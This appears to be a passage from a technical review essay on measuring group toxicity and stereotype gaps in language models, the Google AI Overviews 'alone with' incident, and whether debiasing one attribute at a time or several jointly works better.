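The audit's labels class the model as over-protecting A and under-protecting B, although it treats them identically. The adjusted rates correctly show no difference between the groups. If the model instead refused 30 percent of the harmless prompts about A, it really would over-protect A. The adjusted rate would then rise from 45 to 55 percent, but the gap would fall from +7 to +5 points.

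The reason becomes clear when the formula is rearranged. Let q be the share of toxic prompts in the whole test and qC the share for group C, and let rT and rH be the shares of toxic and harmless prompts about C that the model refuses. Then

Δ = (qC − q)(rT − rH)

If a group has the same mix of prompts as the whole test, its gap is zero no matter how the model treats that group. The gap therefore measures how far the mix of prompts distorted the group's refusal rate. The audit describes it this way in its method section and calls it a measure of protection only in the label on the results.

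The published gaps reached at least 0.4 points for some group in eight models, and in all eight the gap was positive for physical disability and negative for Jewish people. We would expect this agreement if the sign came from the prompts, which were the same for every model. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap for Jewish people was −0.53 points, which supposedly indicates under-protection. Yet the model refused 16.32 percent of the harmless prompts about Jewish people, more than for any other group and almost twice its average of 8.61 percent.

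Refusal rates for harmless prompts are a better measure of over-protection, and harmful compliance rates are better for under-protection. The two judges agreed closely on refusal rates, with a correlation of 0.990 across models, but much less on harmful compliance, with a correlation of 0.356. Both rates are necessary because frequent refusals don't guarantee safety. Airavata refused half of the harmless ToxiGen prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 4.22 percent of the toxic ones.

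### Stereotypes and dialect prejudice

Several studies have found group differences in models that rarely write anything overtly hostile. These studies measure the models' choices, judgments or computing effort, so their results are not toxicity rates.

Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, gave about 45,000 prompts to seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok-4.1-fast. Some tasks openly asked a model to choose between groups, for example for a position of authority. Others were less direct, such as filling in a blank or completing a sentence. The paper's Stereotype Score is the share of answered prompts in which the model made the stereotypical choice. Kumar and colleagues treat 0.5 as neutral, which makes sense for a choice between two options but not for the tasks that offer three or more.

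They conclude that safety training hides bias in tasks that look like bias tests and leaves it in place elsewhere. Their averages only partly support this. On the open decision task, models refused 16.1 percent of prompts, but the answers they gave had a Stereotype Score of 0.980. On sentence completion, they refused 9.7 percent and scored 0.815. GPT-5.4-mini refused 22.9 percent of the decision prompts and made the stereotypical choice in every answer. On sentence completion, it refused 1.6 percent and scored 0.574. Even if every refusal counts as unbiased, it made the stereotypical choice on about 77 percent of the decision prompts and 56 percent of the sentences. The models thus stereotyped more on the decision task, which is the more obvious test of bias. One result does fit their conclusion. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged which of two statements was more plausible, it scored only 0.156,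 so it usually chose against the stereotype.

In the fill-in-the-blank task, models refused 13.6 percent of prompts that linked a racial group to a negative trait and 3.4 percent of those with a positive trait. For gender, the figures were 3.7 and 0.3 percent. Models refused negative prompts about race nearly four times as often as negative prompts about gender. When they did answer, they almost always picked the expected group. Picking a group from a list to match the word "refined" produces no rude text, so a toxicity classifier would not flag it.

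In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (*Nature*, 2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues compared how language models judged the writers of texts in African American English (AAE) and in standard English. The prompts did not mention race. The models associated AAE with more negative traits and were more likely to assign its speakers less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death. When the prompts named African Americans, the models' descriptions were much more positive. The researchers call the dialect bias covert racism and found that preference training widened the difference between the models' overt and covert stereotypes.

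These results concern models' judgments of AAE speakers, whereas Welbl and colleagues and Yang and colleagues counted toxic continuations of AAE tweets in their dialect tests. A model could pass those tests by answering every tweet politely and still recommend worse jobs for the people who wrote them.

*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025), a preprint of a study that *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2026, uses a measure further removed from toxicity. It counts the tokens in the intermediate steps that reasoning models write before they answer. Lee and Lai told a model to sort men's names under "career" and women's names under "family", then to do the reverse. If the reverse takes more tokens, they interpret the difference as a parallel to the slower responses that people give in the Implicit Association Test, a psychological test of automatic associations.

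Lee and Lai ran ten such tests, with 12,920 requests to each of the three commercial models. OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen-3 8B used more tokens for the counter-stereotypical version in most tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the opposite in tests on race and gender, which they attribute to safety mechanisms that flagged or rejected sensitive associations. Extra tokens don't necessarily indicate prejudice, since a model may spend more steps checking an unusual instruction. The tests also included pairs such as flowers and insects, where an effect would harm nobody.

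Evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning reduces such associations. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a reduction for some of them, using a word-sorting test that gives a score of zero when a model shows no preference. For example, if a model pairs 90 percent of career words with men and 80 percent of family words with women, its score is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied ten models and found no significant reduction from reasoning. The associations were strongest for race, and models with stronger associations made more discriminatory choices in simulated medical decisions. This suggests that word associations have practical consequences, but it does not link either the associations or the choices to toxic text.

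### Separate harms or a leftover gap

The title *Redirected, Not Removed* implies that safety training moves bias from one kind of output to another. Critics can object that stereotyping and dialect prejudice are separate harms that existed before the training and would exist without any toxicity gap. Kumar and colleagues themselves classify stereotyping as representational harm, meaning harm in how a model portrays a group, including by leaving it out or presenting its members as all alike. They distinguish it from allocative harm, such as an unfair hiring decision, but either can occur without rude language.

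To show that safety training moved bias from toxicity to stereotyping, researchers would have to measure both in the same model before and after the training. Kumar and colleagues instead compared finished models. They point out that the two Grok models seldom refused and had high Stereotype Scores on all tasks, but Grok differs from Claude and GPT in much more than its safety training. Hofmann and colleagues did examine preference training, but the difference between overt and covert stereotypes can widen without any bias moving, if the overt ones become more positive and the covert ones stay the same.

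The objection is therefore correct about measurement. A Stereotype Score of 0.65 for gender does not measure the toxicity gap between women and men, and a model with no toxic output has no such gap on that test. Such a model may still treat the groups unequally. Someone choosing a model to screen job applicants would learn more from the dialect results than from a toxicity rate of zero.

### The AI Overviews incident

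In August 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers above its search results, produced an offensive difference between groups out of harmless sentences. After a Reddit user posted examples, Tangermann and Christian searched for "I'm alone with an African", and the answer advised them to lock the door and call the emergency services if they felt unsafe (*Google AI Giving Staggeringly Racist "Advice" About Being Alone With Certain Groups*, 2026). A search about an Indian also produced a warning.

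The reply was very different for some other nationalities. Hajdari (2026), in *Coffee for a Frenchman, police for an Algerian*, reports that the reply to a search about a Briton suggested making tea, and the reply about an Italian mentioned charm and "animated conversation". The reply about an Algerian gave police numbers. One exception to the pattern was the reply about a Haitian, which said that nationality made no difference.

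None of the quoted advice is rude or hateful. A toxicity classifier that scored each answer separately would probably rate them all harmless, so the measured toxicity gap would be close to zero. The bias is visible only when the answers are compared, as in a counterfactual prompt pair.

Google replied on 20 August that "the results for this type of search are not what they should be" and that it was working on improvements. It said that the answers varied with the exact search and that the problem was not specific to one group. According to Shopifreaks' *Google says it is fixing AI Overviews* (2026), which summarises the Futurism report, Google explained that the word "alone" had triggered a safety flag. Shopifreaks adds that a search about someone from Virginia Beach still brought up the warning after the searches about nationalities had become neutral. That supports Google's explanation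 for why warnings appeared, but it doesn't explain why a search about an African triggered the warning when one about a Briton did not. Hajdari writes that the same searches gave different results by 26 August.

The French outlet Next tried similar prompts on the Gemini chatbot, ChatGPT and Claude. Hajdari reports that all three responded more favourably to Western nationalities than to several African ones and described Romani people as dangerous. Gemini reacted to the bare statement, while the other two reacted only to a direct question. These results make it less likely that a fault limited to Google's search product is the whole explanation, but they also come from a journalist's trials rather than a controlled sample.

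Such reports show that the answers occurred, but not how often. In *Reflections on Google's AI Overview for "am alone with a muslim" query*, Mitra (2026), who studies search systems, reproduced a harmful answer about Muslims but got none for Christians or Hindus. Other users reported harmful answers about other religions. Mitra thinks the results almost certainly depend on place, time and user, and possibly on the model's random sampling.

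People also share shocking answers more often than dull ones. Suppose one search in a thousand produces a warning, whichever group it names. If 50,000 people try the search with one nationality and 5,000 try it with another, about 50 will see a warning for the first and 5 for the second. A reader who counted screenshots would infer a tenfold gap where none exists. The reader could also miss a real gap if few people tested the group that fared worst.

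To estimate a rate, researchers would need to use a fixed list of groups and identical wording, repeat the test many times from several locations, and count every answer, including the harmless ones. Outside researchers could have run this test while the warnings were still appearing. After Google changed the system, only its own records could show how many people had received the warnings.

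## Correcting one attribute at a time or several together

A correction aimed at gender can also improve or worsen what a model writes about race, religion or age. After researchers trained three chat models on questions about gender, the models answered questions about race more accurately but gave unfounded answers about people's physical appearance more often. Correcting several attributes together avoided such losses in a few tests. But most of the evidence concerns stereotypes in small models, and no published study appears to compare joint with separate correction on toxicity gaps.

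### Shared directions and shared examples

Many debiasing methods find a direction in a model's hidden states that separates two groups, such as women and men, and remove it. Let v be the gender direction, r the difference between two racial groups, and u the direction that makes toxic output more likely, all of length one. In a simple linear model, race contributes u·r to the toxicity difference between the racial groups. The dot stands for the overlap between two directions, which is zero when they are at right angles. Removing v changes the contribution to

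u·r − (v·r)(u·v)

If gender and race do not overlap, v·r is zero and removing the gender direction leaves the race difference, u·r, unchanged. If they overlap, with v·r at 0.5 and u·r at 0.2, the result depends on u·v. Removing the gender direction eliminates the race difference when u·v is 0.4 and doubles it to 0.4 when u·v is −0.4. Overlap between attributes therefore makes spillover likely, but it does not determine whether the spillover helps.

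Several studies have measured this overlap. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) examines CLIP, a model that represents images and text as lists of 512 numbers. Using photographs of faces, it identifies the 100 numbers most useful for predicting each of three attributes: age, gender and race. The three pairs of attributes share 20, 31 and 37 numbers. Two random sets of 100 would share about 20, so only two of the pairs clearly overlap more than chance. But even chance overlap matters, because a method that overwrites all 100 gender numbers would also overwrite about 20 of the numbers most useful for predicting another attribute.

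In language models, a direction may also affect more groups than the two it was trained to separate. Drechsel and Herbold (2025), in *GRADIEND*, learned which weight changes separate pairs of groups in seven models. The direction trained to separate Black from white people often separated white people from everyone else. Correcting along it could change text about Asian people, even though the training pairs did not include them.

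Attributes share training examples too. A sentence about a Black woman involves both gender and race, so rewriting or deleting it affects what the model learns about each. Training can also teach general habits, such as answering "unknown" when a question gives too little information, and the model may apply them to every attribute.

### Equal rates that hide a gap

An intersectional gap is a difference between subgroups defined by more than one attribute, such as Black women and white women. It can exist even if there is no gap by gender or by race. The table shows invented toxicity rates for a model tested with the same number of prompts in each subgroup.

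| | Women | Men | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| White | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Average | 15% | 15% | 15% |

The model writes toxic text about women and men at the same average rate, and the same is true for Black and white people. But it writes toxic text about Black women twice as often as about Black men, and about white men twice as often as about white women. A developer who checked gender and race separately would find no gap to correct.

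Separate corrections can even produce this pattern. Suppose the rate is 30 percent for Black women and 10 percent for each of the other three subgroups. The gender gap is 10 points, so a gender correction lowers both rates for women by 10 points, to 20 percent for Black women and 0 for white women. The race gap is still 10 points, so a race correction then lowers both rates for Black people by 10 points. Black women and white men are then at 10 percent, and Black men and white women at 0. The overall gender and race gaps are both zero, but a 10-point gap between subgroups remains.

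Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, cite the same problem from earlier work on classifiers, where Kearns and colleagues showed that fairness for separate groups does not guarantee fairness for their intersections. Testing intersections also takes more data, with about four times as many prompts needed to measure how much the gender gap differs between two racial groups as to measure the overall gender gap with the same precision.

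Adding single-attribute corrections together may still be a reasonable approximation in some models. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) tests this in an image generator by adding the direction for "white" to the direction for "female". The sum had a cosine similarity above 0.87 with the direction found directly for white women (1 would mean the same direction). For most identities, using the sum instead of the direct direction changed how often the generator produced the intended group by less than 3 percent. An equivalent test for toxic text would have to compare toxicity rates in each subgroup.

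### Spillover between stereotypes

Chand and colleagues corrected ten language models (1 to 7 billion parameters) for one attribute at a time, either gender, race, religion or profession. They then tested all four attributes with StereoSet, a set of short contexts, each with three possible continuations. For "My neighbor is Hispanic", the stereotypical continuation is "He doesn't speak English", the anti-stereotypical one says that he went to college and is a teacher, and the unrelated one is about dogs.

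They used four techniques:

- Logit steering, despite its name, removes a bias direction from the hidden states of the second-to-last layer.
- Activation patching does the same in the last five layers.
- BiasEdit changes some of the model's weights so that the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical continuations become equally likely.
- Prompt debiasing tells the model to avoid a particular bias and gives examples.

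StereoSet's stereotype score (SS) is the percentage of contexts for which the model gives the stereotypical continuation a higher probability than the anti-stereotypical one. A score of 50 means no overall preference. The language modelling score (LMS) is the percentage for which at least one of these two continuations is more probable than the unrelated one. The ICAT score combines them:

ICAT = LMS × min(SS, 100 − SS) / 50

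Ten models, four techniques and four target attributes gave 160 corrections. Only 20.6 percent of them significantly improved the ICAT score for the targeted attribute. In the 480 tests on other attributes, the score got significantly worse 31.5 percent of the time. These two figures don't show the net effect, because they leave out cases in which the target got worse or another attribute improved.

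Much of the harm may come from general damage to the model. Corrections for race lowered the ICAT score for profession by 3.20 points on average, and corrections for profession lowered it by nearly the same amount, 3.16. The score can also fall without any increase in stereotyping. If SS stays at 60 while LMS drops from 90 to 86, the ICAT score falls from 72.0 to 68.8, which is about the average loss. LMS dropped in seven of the ten models, and smaller models generally lost more.

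Three of the techniques also failed in most runs at their main task, lowering the stereotype score for the targeted attribute. Prompt debiasing lowered it in 45 percent of runs, activation patching in 42.5 percent and logit steering in 35 percent, compared with 72.5 percent for BiasEdit. The average spillover of these methods is therefore a poor guide to the spillover of a correction that works. BiasEdit may have done better partly because it was trained on StereoSet examples.

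Religion had the largest spillovers in both directions. Chand and colleagues suggest that models learn about religion together with ethnicity, gender roles and professions, so that changing one disturbs the others. But the test had only 78 items on religion, compared with 242 on gender, 827 on profession and 976 on race. If one item in eight switched its result at random, the standard error of the change would be about 4 points for religion and 1 point for race. Religion would then tend to show the most extreme results even if it were no more entangled with the other attributes than they are with each other. The researchers also mention this explanation.

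Correcting one attribute sometimes reduced stereotyping on another. The three largest reductions of this kind all came from BiasEdit. In two of them, the model also became better at rejecting unrelated continuations. In the third, its LMS fell by more than 20 percent, so the lower stereotype score is not much of an improvement because the model no longer follows the context.

### Training on gender alone

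In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used DPO to train the chat versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,847 questions about gender from BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social bias. The correction clearly worked on gender, its target. They also tested the trained models on all nine BBQ attributes, with the questions about transgender people as a separate category.

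Each BBQ question comes in two forms. In the ambiguous form of one question, parents choose between a preschool with a male teacher and one with a female teacher, and the question is who is a good preschool teacher. The text does not give enough information to tell, so the correct answer is "not answerable". The other form adds facts about the two teachers that settle the question.

Across both question forms combined, accuracy rose for every attribute in every model, by an average of 14.5 percentage points for Mistral, 7.6 for Llama and 3.7 for Qwen. Results were less uniform on the ambiguous questions. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

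| Attribute and form | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (held-out questions), ambiguous | +10.8 | +19.8 | +0.6 |
| Race or ethnicity, ambiguous | +6.6 | +11.6 | +1.5 |
| Disability, ambiguous | +2.2 | −4.0 | +4.2 |
| Sexual orientation, ambiguous | −0.2 | −5.6 | −0.2 |
| Physical appearance, ambiguous | −11.0 | −14.3 | −2.4 |
| Physical appearance, enough information | +25.1 | +20.3 | +8.8 |

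The improvement on race is a clear case of helpful spillover. All three models also became more accurate on the race questions that gave enough information, by 1.3 to 25.5 points. For physical appearance, the loss on ambiguous questions was statistically significant in every model. The tuned models apparently became more willing to pick one of the two people, which is correct only when the text supports the choice.

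The paper reports a drop of 2.09 points for Qwen on sexual orientation, but its combined accuracy for both forms implies a drop of about 0.2, which fits the reported p-value of 1.00. (The same table also lists a p-value of 1.611, although a p-value cannot exceed 1.) The losses for sexual orientation and disability were therefore significant only in Llama.

Mistral's gains also call for some caution because, before training, it often did not answer with a single letter as instructed. The accuracy figures leave those answers out, so they cover somewhat different questions before and after training. That difference cannot explain Mistral's loss on physical appearance, where the number of correct answers to ambiguous questions fell from about 672 to 612.

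Accuracy does not show whether the new mistakes followed stereotypes. If a model wrongly picked the heavier and the thinner person equally often, it would be less accurate but not more biased against either. The experiment also had no control model trained on questions that mention no social group. Such a model might have learned the multiple-choice format and when to answer "not answerable" just as well. If so, the gains on race would have little to do with gender. Paraschou and colleagues acknowledge that they could not fully separate what the models learned about content from what they learned about format.

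A 2024 study of ordinary classifiers by Chen and colleagues tested many combinations of methods and data. Improving fairness for one attribute reduced it for another in 57.5 percent of cases on average, and in up to 88.3 percent.

### Pooled data and fused modules

The simplest joint correction adds up a loss for each attribute, as UDDIA does for toxicity and either gender or race. The developer has to choose the weight of each loss. With equal weights, a change to the model that lowers the gender loss by 2 and raises the race loss by 1 still counts as progress, because the total falls by 1.

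Training on a mixed collection of examples also uses a kind of summed loss, since every example adds to the total. In *Multiple-Debias*, Liang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built such a collection from Wikipedia in five languages by swapping words for gender, race and religion, such as "he" and "she" or "Jewish" and "Christian". They measured bias with CrowS-Pairs, which contains pairs of sentences that mention different groups. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, and 50 percent is neutral, as with StereoSet.

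With the swapped data alone, the multilingual model mBERT was 4.85 points from neutral on gender, up from 4.71 originally. Adding a self-debiasing step and training only a small set of prompt parameters reduced the distance to 2.24 points. This method needs word lists in every language but only one consumer graphics card. Liang and colleagues mainly compare multilingual with single-language debiasing, so their results do not show what pooling the attributes contributed.

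In *MAFIA*, Jain, Sathe and colleagues (2024) come closer to a direct comparison. They added adapters (small trainable layers) to the language model BERT. Some versions had an adapter for a single attribute, such as gender or race, trained on text with that attribute's words swapped. Another had a single adapter trained on all the swapped text. The full MAFIA method uses separate adapters for gender, race, religion and profession, and an extra layer learns to combine them while the model trains on its final task.

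That task was to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning. The gap is the average absolute difference between groups in the ratings for otherwise identical sentences. The first column of figures shows the correlation with human ratings on an ordinary similarity test.

| Version of BERT | Correlation | Gender gap | Race gap | Religion gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
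| Gender adapter | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Race adapter | 0.46 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Religion adapter | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| One adapter for all | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Fused adapters (MAFIA) | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The race adapter halved the gender gap but nearly tripled the religion gap. The single adapter for all attributes avoided that increase but brought little improvement. Fusing the separate adapters reduced all three gaps and gave the highest correlation, although the gender adapter alone left a smaller gender gap.

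A model could get a gap of zero by giving every pair of sentences the same rating. The separate adapters came closer to doing this than the original model did, because their ratings varied much less. Jain and colleagues therefore also report "useful fairness", the correlation multiplied by one minus the average gap. It rose from 0.69 for the original model to 0.77 for MAFIA, but more than half of this gain came from better correlation rather than smaller gaps.

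Fused adapters need a separate training run for each attribute and labelled examples for the final task, but developers can add or remove an attribute without retraining the others. Generating the word pairs cost less than 10 dollars. Jain and colleagues also report less bias when the model classified texts as toxic, even for attributes that no adapter covered. That result could help build fairer scoring tools, but it does not concern toxicity in generated text.

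### Combining steering vectors

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that shifts a model's hidden states in a chosen direction as it processes text. Applying several at once can make them cancel out or push the model too far. Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Attribute Steering of Language Models via Targeted Intervention*, developed MAT-Steer to limit this. With a for the hidden state of a token and θ₁, θ₂ and so on for the vectors, the new hidden state is

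a + G₁(a)θ₁ + G₂(a)θ₂ + …

Each G is a gate between 0 and 1 that depends on the token. In "How has immigration harmed the job market?", the gate for bias should be nearly closed for "the" and open for "harmed". The training loss adds up how far the corrected hidden states are from those of good examples of each attribute. Other terms in the loss keep the gates closed when no correction is needed and push the vectors towards right angles with each other.

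Nguyen and colleagues trained MAT-Steer for truthfulness, toxicity and bias together. On Llama-3.1-8B, it outperformed supervised fine-tuning, DPO and earlier steering methods on tests of all three, with an average accuracy gain of about 3 percent. It matched fine-tuning with less than a fifth of the training data. The method does not change the model's weights, but it needs good and bad examples of each attribute and access to the hidden states.

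These tests treat bias and toxicity as separate attributes, so they do not show whether the gap in toxicity between text about women and text about men narrowed. Vectors at right angles can still interact, because later layers combine their effects nonlinearly.

*EquiSteer* (2026) steers two image generators towards equal numbers of women and men and equal numbers of people from five racial groups. With both corrections active, the share of women was on average within 1.3 percentage points of one half across eight professions, about as close as with the gender correction alone. Adding corrections for age and body type did not materially worsen the results for any attribute. Correcting one attribute therefore does not always worsen the results for another, although the share of women in a set of pictures is a much simpler target than the toxicity of a text.

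### Training for the worst group

A summed loss can improve while one group is left behind. Worst-group training instead minimises the highest loss of any group:

min over θ of max over g of E[loss for group g]

Here θ stands for the model's weights and E for the average over the group's examples. Suppose the losses are 1 for group A and 3 for group B. One change lowers A's loss to 0, and another lowers B's to 2.5. The first gives the smaller sum (3 instead of 3.5), but the second gives the smaller maximum (2.5 instead of 3).

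Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026), in *Robust Debias*, adapted this idea to BERT and three similar models, which fill in missing words rather than write long texts. They trained the models on about 157,000 template sentences on gender, race and religion to fill in the masked word for a group, such as "dads". Their method, RobustDebias, uses a small extra network to sort the sentences into six clusters, giving more weight to attributes with fewer examples. It then trains mainly on the sentences with the highest losses in the clusters.

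The groups in this objective are therefore clusters or whole attributes. Sentences about women and sentences about men both belong to the gender attribute, and the loss does not compare them. To apply the method to a toxicity gap, researchers would have to define women and men as separate groups and replace the word-prediction loss with a measure of toxicity.

Gandhi and colleagues compared one RobustDebias model with three methods that train a separate model for each attribute. The table shows the results for BERT. The bias columns give the distance from the neutral score of 50, so lower is better.

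| Method | StereoSet bias | CrowS-Pairs, gender | CrowS-Pairs, race | LMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDebias, separate models | 3.16 | 3.15 | 2.49 | 63.71 |
| CausalDebias, separate models | 2.91 | 3.25 | 2.89 | 74.85 |
| FineDeb, separate models | 4.65 | 4.55 | 3.69 | 85.23 |
| RobustDebias, one model | 2.25 | 2.25 | 6.67 | 85.35 |

The single model did best in three columns of the table but had by far the most racial bias on CrowS-Pairs. On SEAT, which compares the model's internal representations of sentences, it had less gender and racial bias than all three separate methods. The methods also differ in their losses and training data, so the table does not isolate the effect of joint training.

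Adding more attributes sometimes moved a model's scores further from neutral. When Gandhi and colleagues added sentences on age, ability and body type, which outnumbered the original sentences, BERT's distance from a neutral score on CrowS-Pairs rose from 0.9 to 12.9 points for religion and from 2.3 to 5.6 for gender. RoBERTa's scores on the three original attributes changed by less than 1.5 points.

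A better-controlled experiment in the paper's appendix uses the same method and data but changes the order of training. The researchers compared training on all six attributes at once with training on gender, race and religion first and the other three afterwards. Combined training brought the StereoSet score closer to neutral in six of eight comparisons, but no difference was larger than 2 points. This is weak evidence for combined training, and the experiment did not test correcting one attribute at a time.

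RobustDebias requires data that identify which attribute each sentence concerns, but not lists of stereotyped words. It runs on one graphics card for up to 20 passes through the data. It produces a single model, which is a practical advantage because users need one model that treats them fairly by both gender and race.

### Attributes left out of training

In *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models*, Lan, Wang and colleagues (2026) corrected gender and race bias together, then tested seven other attributes. Their method, HEIMAT, first has the model complete prompts that reveal which groups it associates with a job, a hobby or a trait. HEIMAT uses the answers to build sets of prompts that differ only in the group named. It then trains the model to give the same word probabilities for every prompt in a set, by minimising the average KL divergence between each prompt's distribution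 and the set's mean distribution.

The table shows BERT's CrowS-Pairs scores before and after the correction, and whether they moved closer to 50.

| Attribute | Before | After | Closer to neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (corrected) | 58.01 | 50.00 | Yes |
| Race (corrected) | 58.12 | 47.48 | Yes |
| Religion | 71.39 | 43.81 | Yes |
| Sexual orientation | 67.92 | 45.24 | Yes |
| Socioeconomic status | 59.93 | 54.07 | Yes |
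| Physical appearance | 63.46 | 58.73 | Yes |
| Disability | 61.68 | 58.33 | Yes |
| Nationality | 62.94 | 64.15 | No |
| Age | 55.23 | 63.22 | No |

Five of the seven untargeted attributes improved. The scores for religion and sexual orientation went past 50, so BERT now slightly preferred the anti-stereotypical sentences. Age worsened the most, by 8 points, but that is a change of only about seven sentence pairs, and the new score corresponds to 55 of 87 pairs.

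HEIMAT gave similar results in four other models, two English and two French. Across all five, 26 of the 35 scores for untargeted attributes moved closer to neutral. So did 7 of the 10 scores for gender and race, a similar proportion. Lan and colleagues conclude that different biases are probably connected inside the models. Another possible explanation is that the training made the models' preferences between sentences more random, which would pull every score towards 50. If a model with a score of 70 chose at random in half of the pairs, its score would drop to 60 without any change in the other half. After further training for each standard language test, the corrected BERT still performed normally, so any such randomness did not noticeably damage its general abilities.

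HEIMAT took half an hour on a powerful graphics card, while AutoDebias took 20 hours on the same equipment. HEIMAT needs a few prompt templates but no labelled preferences. Lan and colleagues did not train versions for gender alone and race alone, so their results cannot show whether correcting the two together was better.

### Less toxicity or more equality

A method can close a toxicity gap by making the model more toxic about the group that fared better. Suppose a model writes toxic text in 20 percent of answers about women and 10 percent of answers about men. The table shows three possible results of a correction.

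| Result | Women | Men | Absolute gap | Worst-group rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10% | 0 points | 10% | 10% |
| B | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 20% | 20% |
| C | 12% | 4% | 8 points | 12% | 8% |

A and B have the same gap, but B helps nobody and harms men. C leaves a gap of 8 points and a higher ratio than before, yet both groups are much better off. A developer who judged the correction only by the gap would prefer B to C.

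The same mistake can enter a training objective. Suppose a model is trained to minimise the average rate plus λ times the absolute gap. The original model scores 15 + 10λ and result B scores 20, so raising the rate for men improves the score when λ is above 0.5. When λ is above 1.5, B even scores better than C.

A related weakness of methods that only match distributions is that they don't necessarily reduce toxicity. HEIMAT's loss would be zero if toxic continuations were equally likely for women and men, whether the rate was 5 percent or 20 percent. Because it pulls each distribution towards the mean, it could even raise the lower rate. A separate toxicity loss can counteract this, which is an argument for detoxifying and debiasing together.

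Minimising the worst-group rate would rule out B when A or C is available, because raising the rate for men never lowers the maximum. It would not distinguish C from a model with a rate of 12 percent for both groups, but the average rate could break such ties. The groups should include intersections, since a method that minimises the higher of the rates for women and men can still leave the rate for Black women high.

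### An experiment that would settle the question

A fair comparison would start from one recent open model and apply the same correction method, with the same amount of training data and computing time, in several versions:

1. No correction.
2. Detoxification alone.
3. Detoxification with a correction for gender alone, and another version for race alone.
4. Detoxification with both corrections one after the other, in each order.
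5. Detoxification with both corrections together, using a summed loss in one version and worst-group training over the subgroups in another.
6. Detoxification with the same amount of extra training on text that mentions no social group.

The last version is the control that the test of gender-only DPO lacked. If this control changed the race gap as much as the gender correction did, the effect would come from extra training in general rather than from a link between gender and race.

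The prompts should be openings that often lead to toxic text, with a matching version of each for every combination of gender and race. Researchers should tune the strength of each correction so that all the models produce text of similar fluency. At least two classifiers should score the continuations, and people should check a sample from every subgroup.

An evaluation needs about 1,900 prompts per subgroup, with one continuation each, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between toxicity rates of 6 and 4 percent. It needs about twice as many to detect a 2-point difference between the gaps left by two methods, although using matched prompts should reduce both numbers. Each correction would also need several training runs, because a method's effect can't be distinguished from chance variation in training with only one.

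The main result would be the toxicity rate for each subgroup. Joint correction would be the better choice if it lowered the worst subgroup's rate further than correcting the attributes in sequence did, without raising the rate for any other subgroup. If sequential correction did equally well in either order, developers could correct attributes separately and add new ones as needed.
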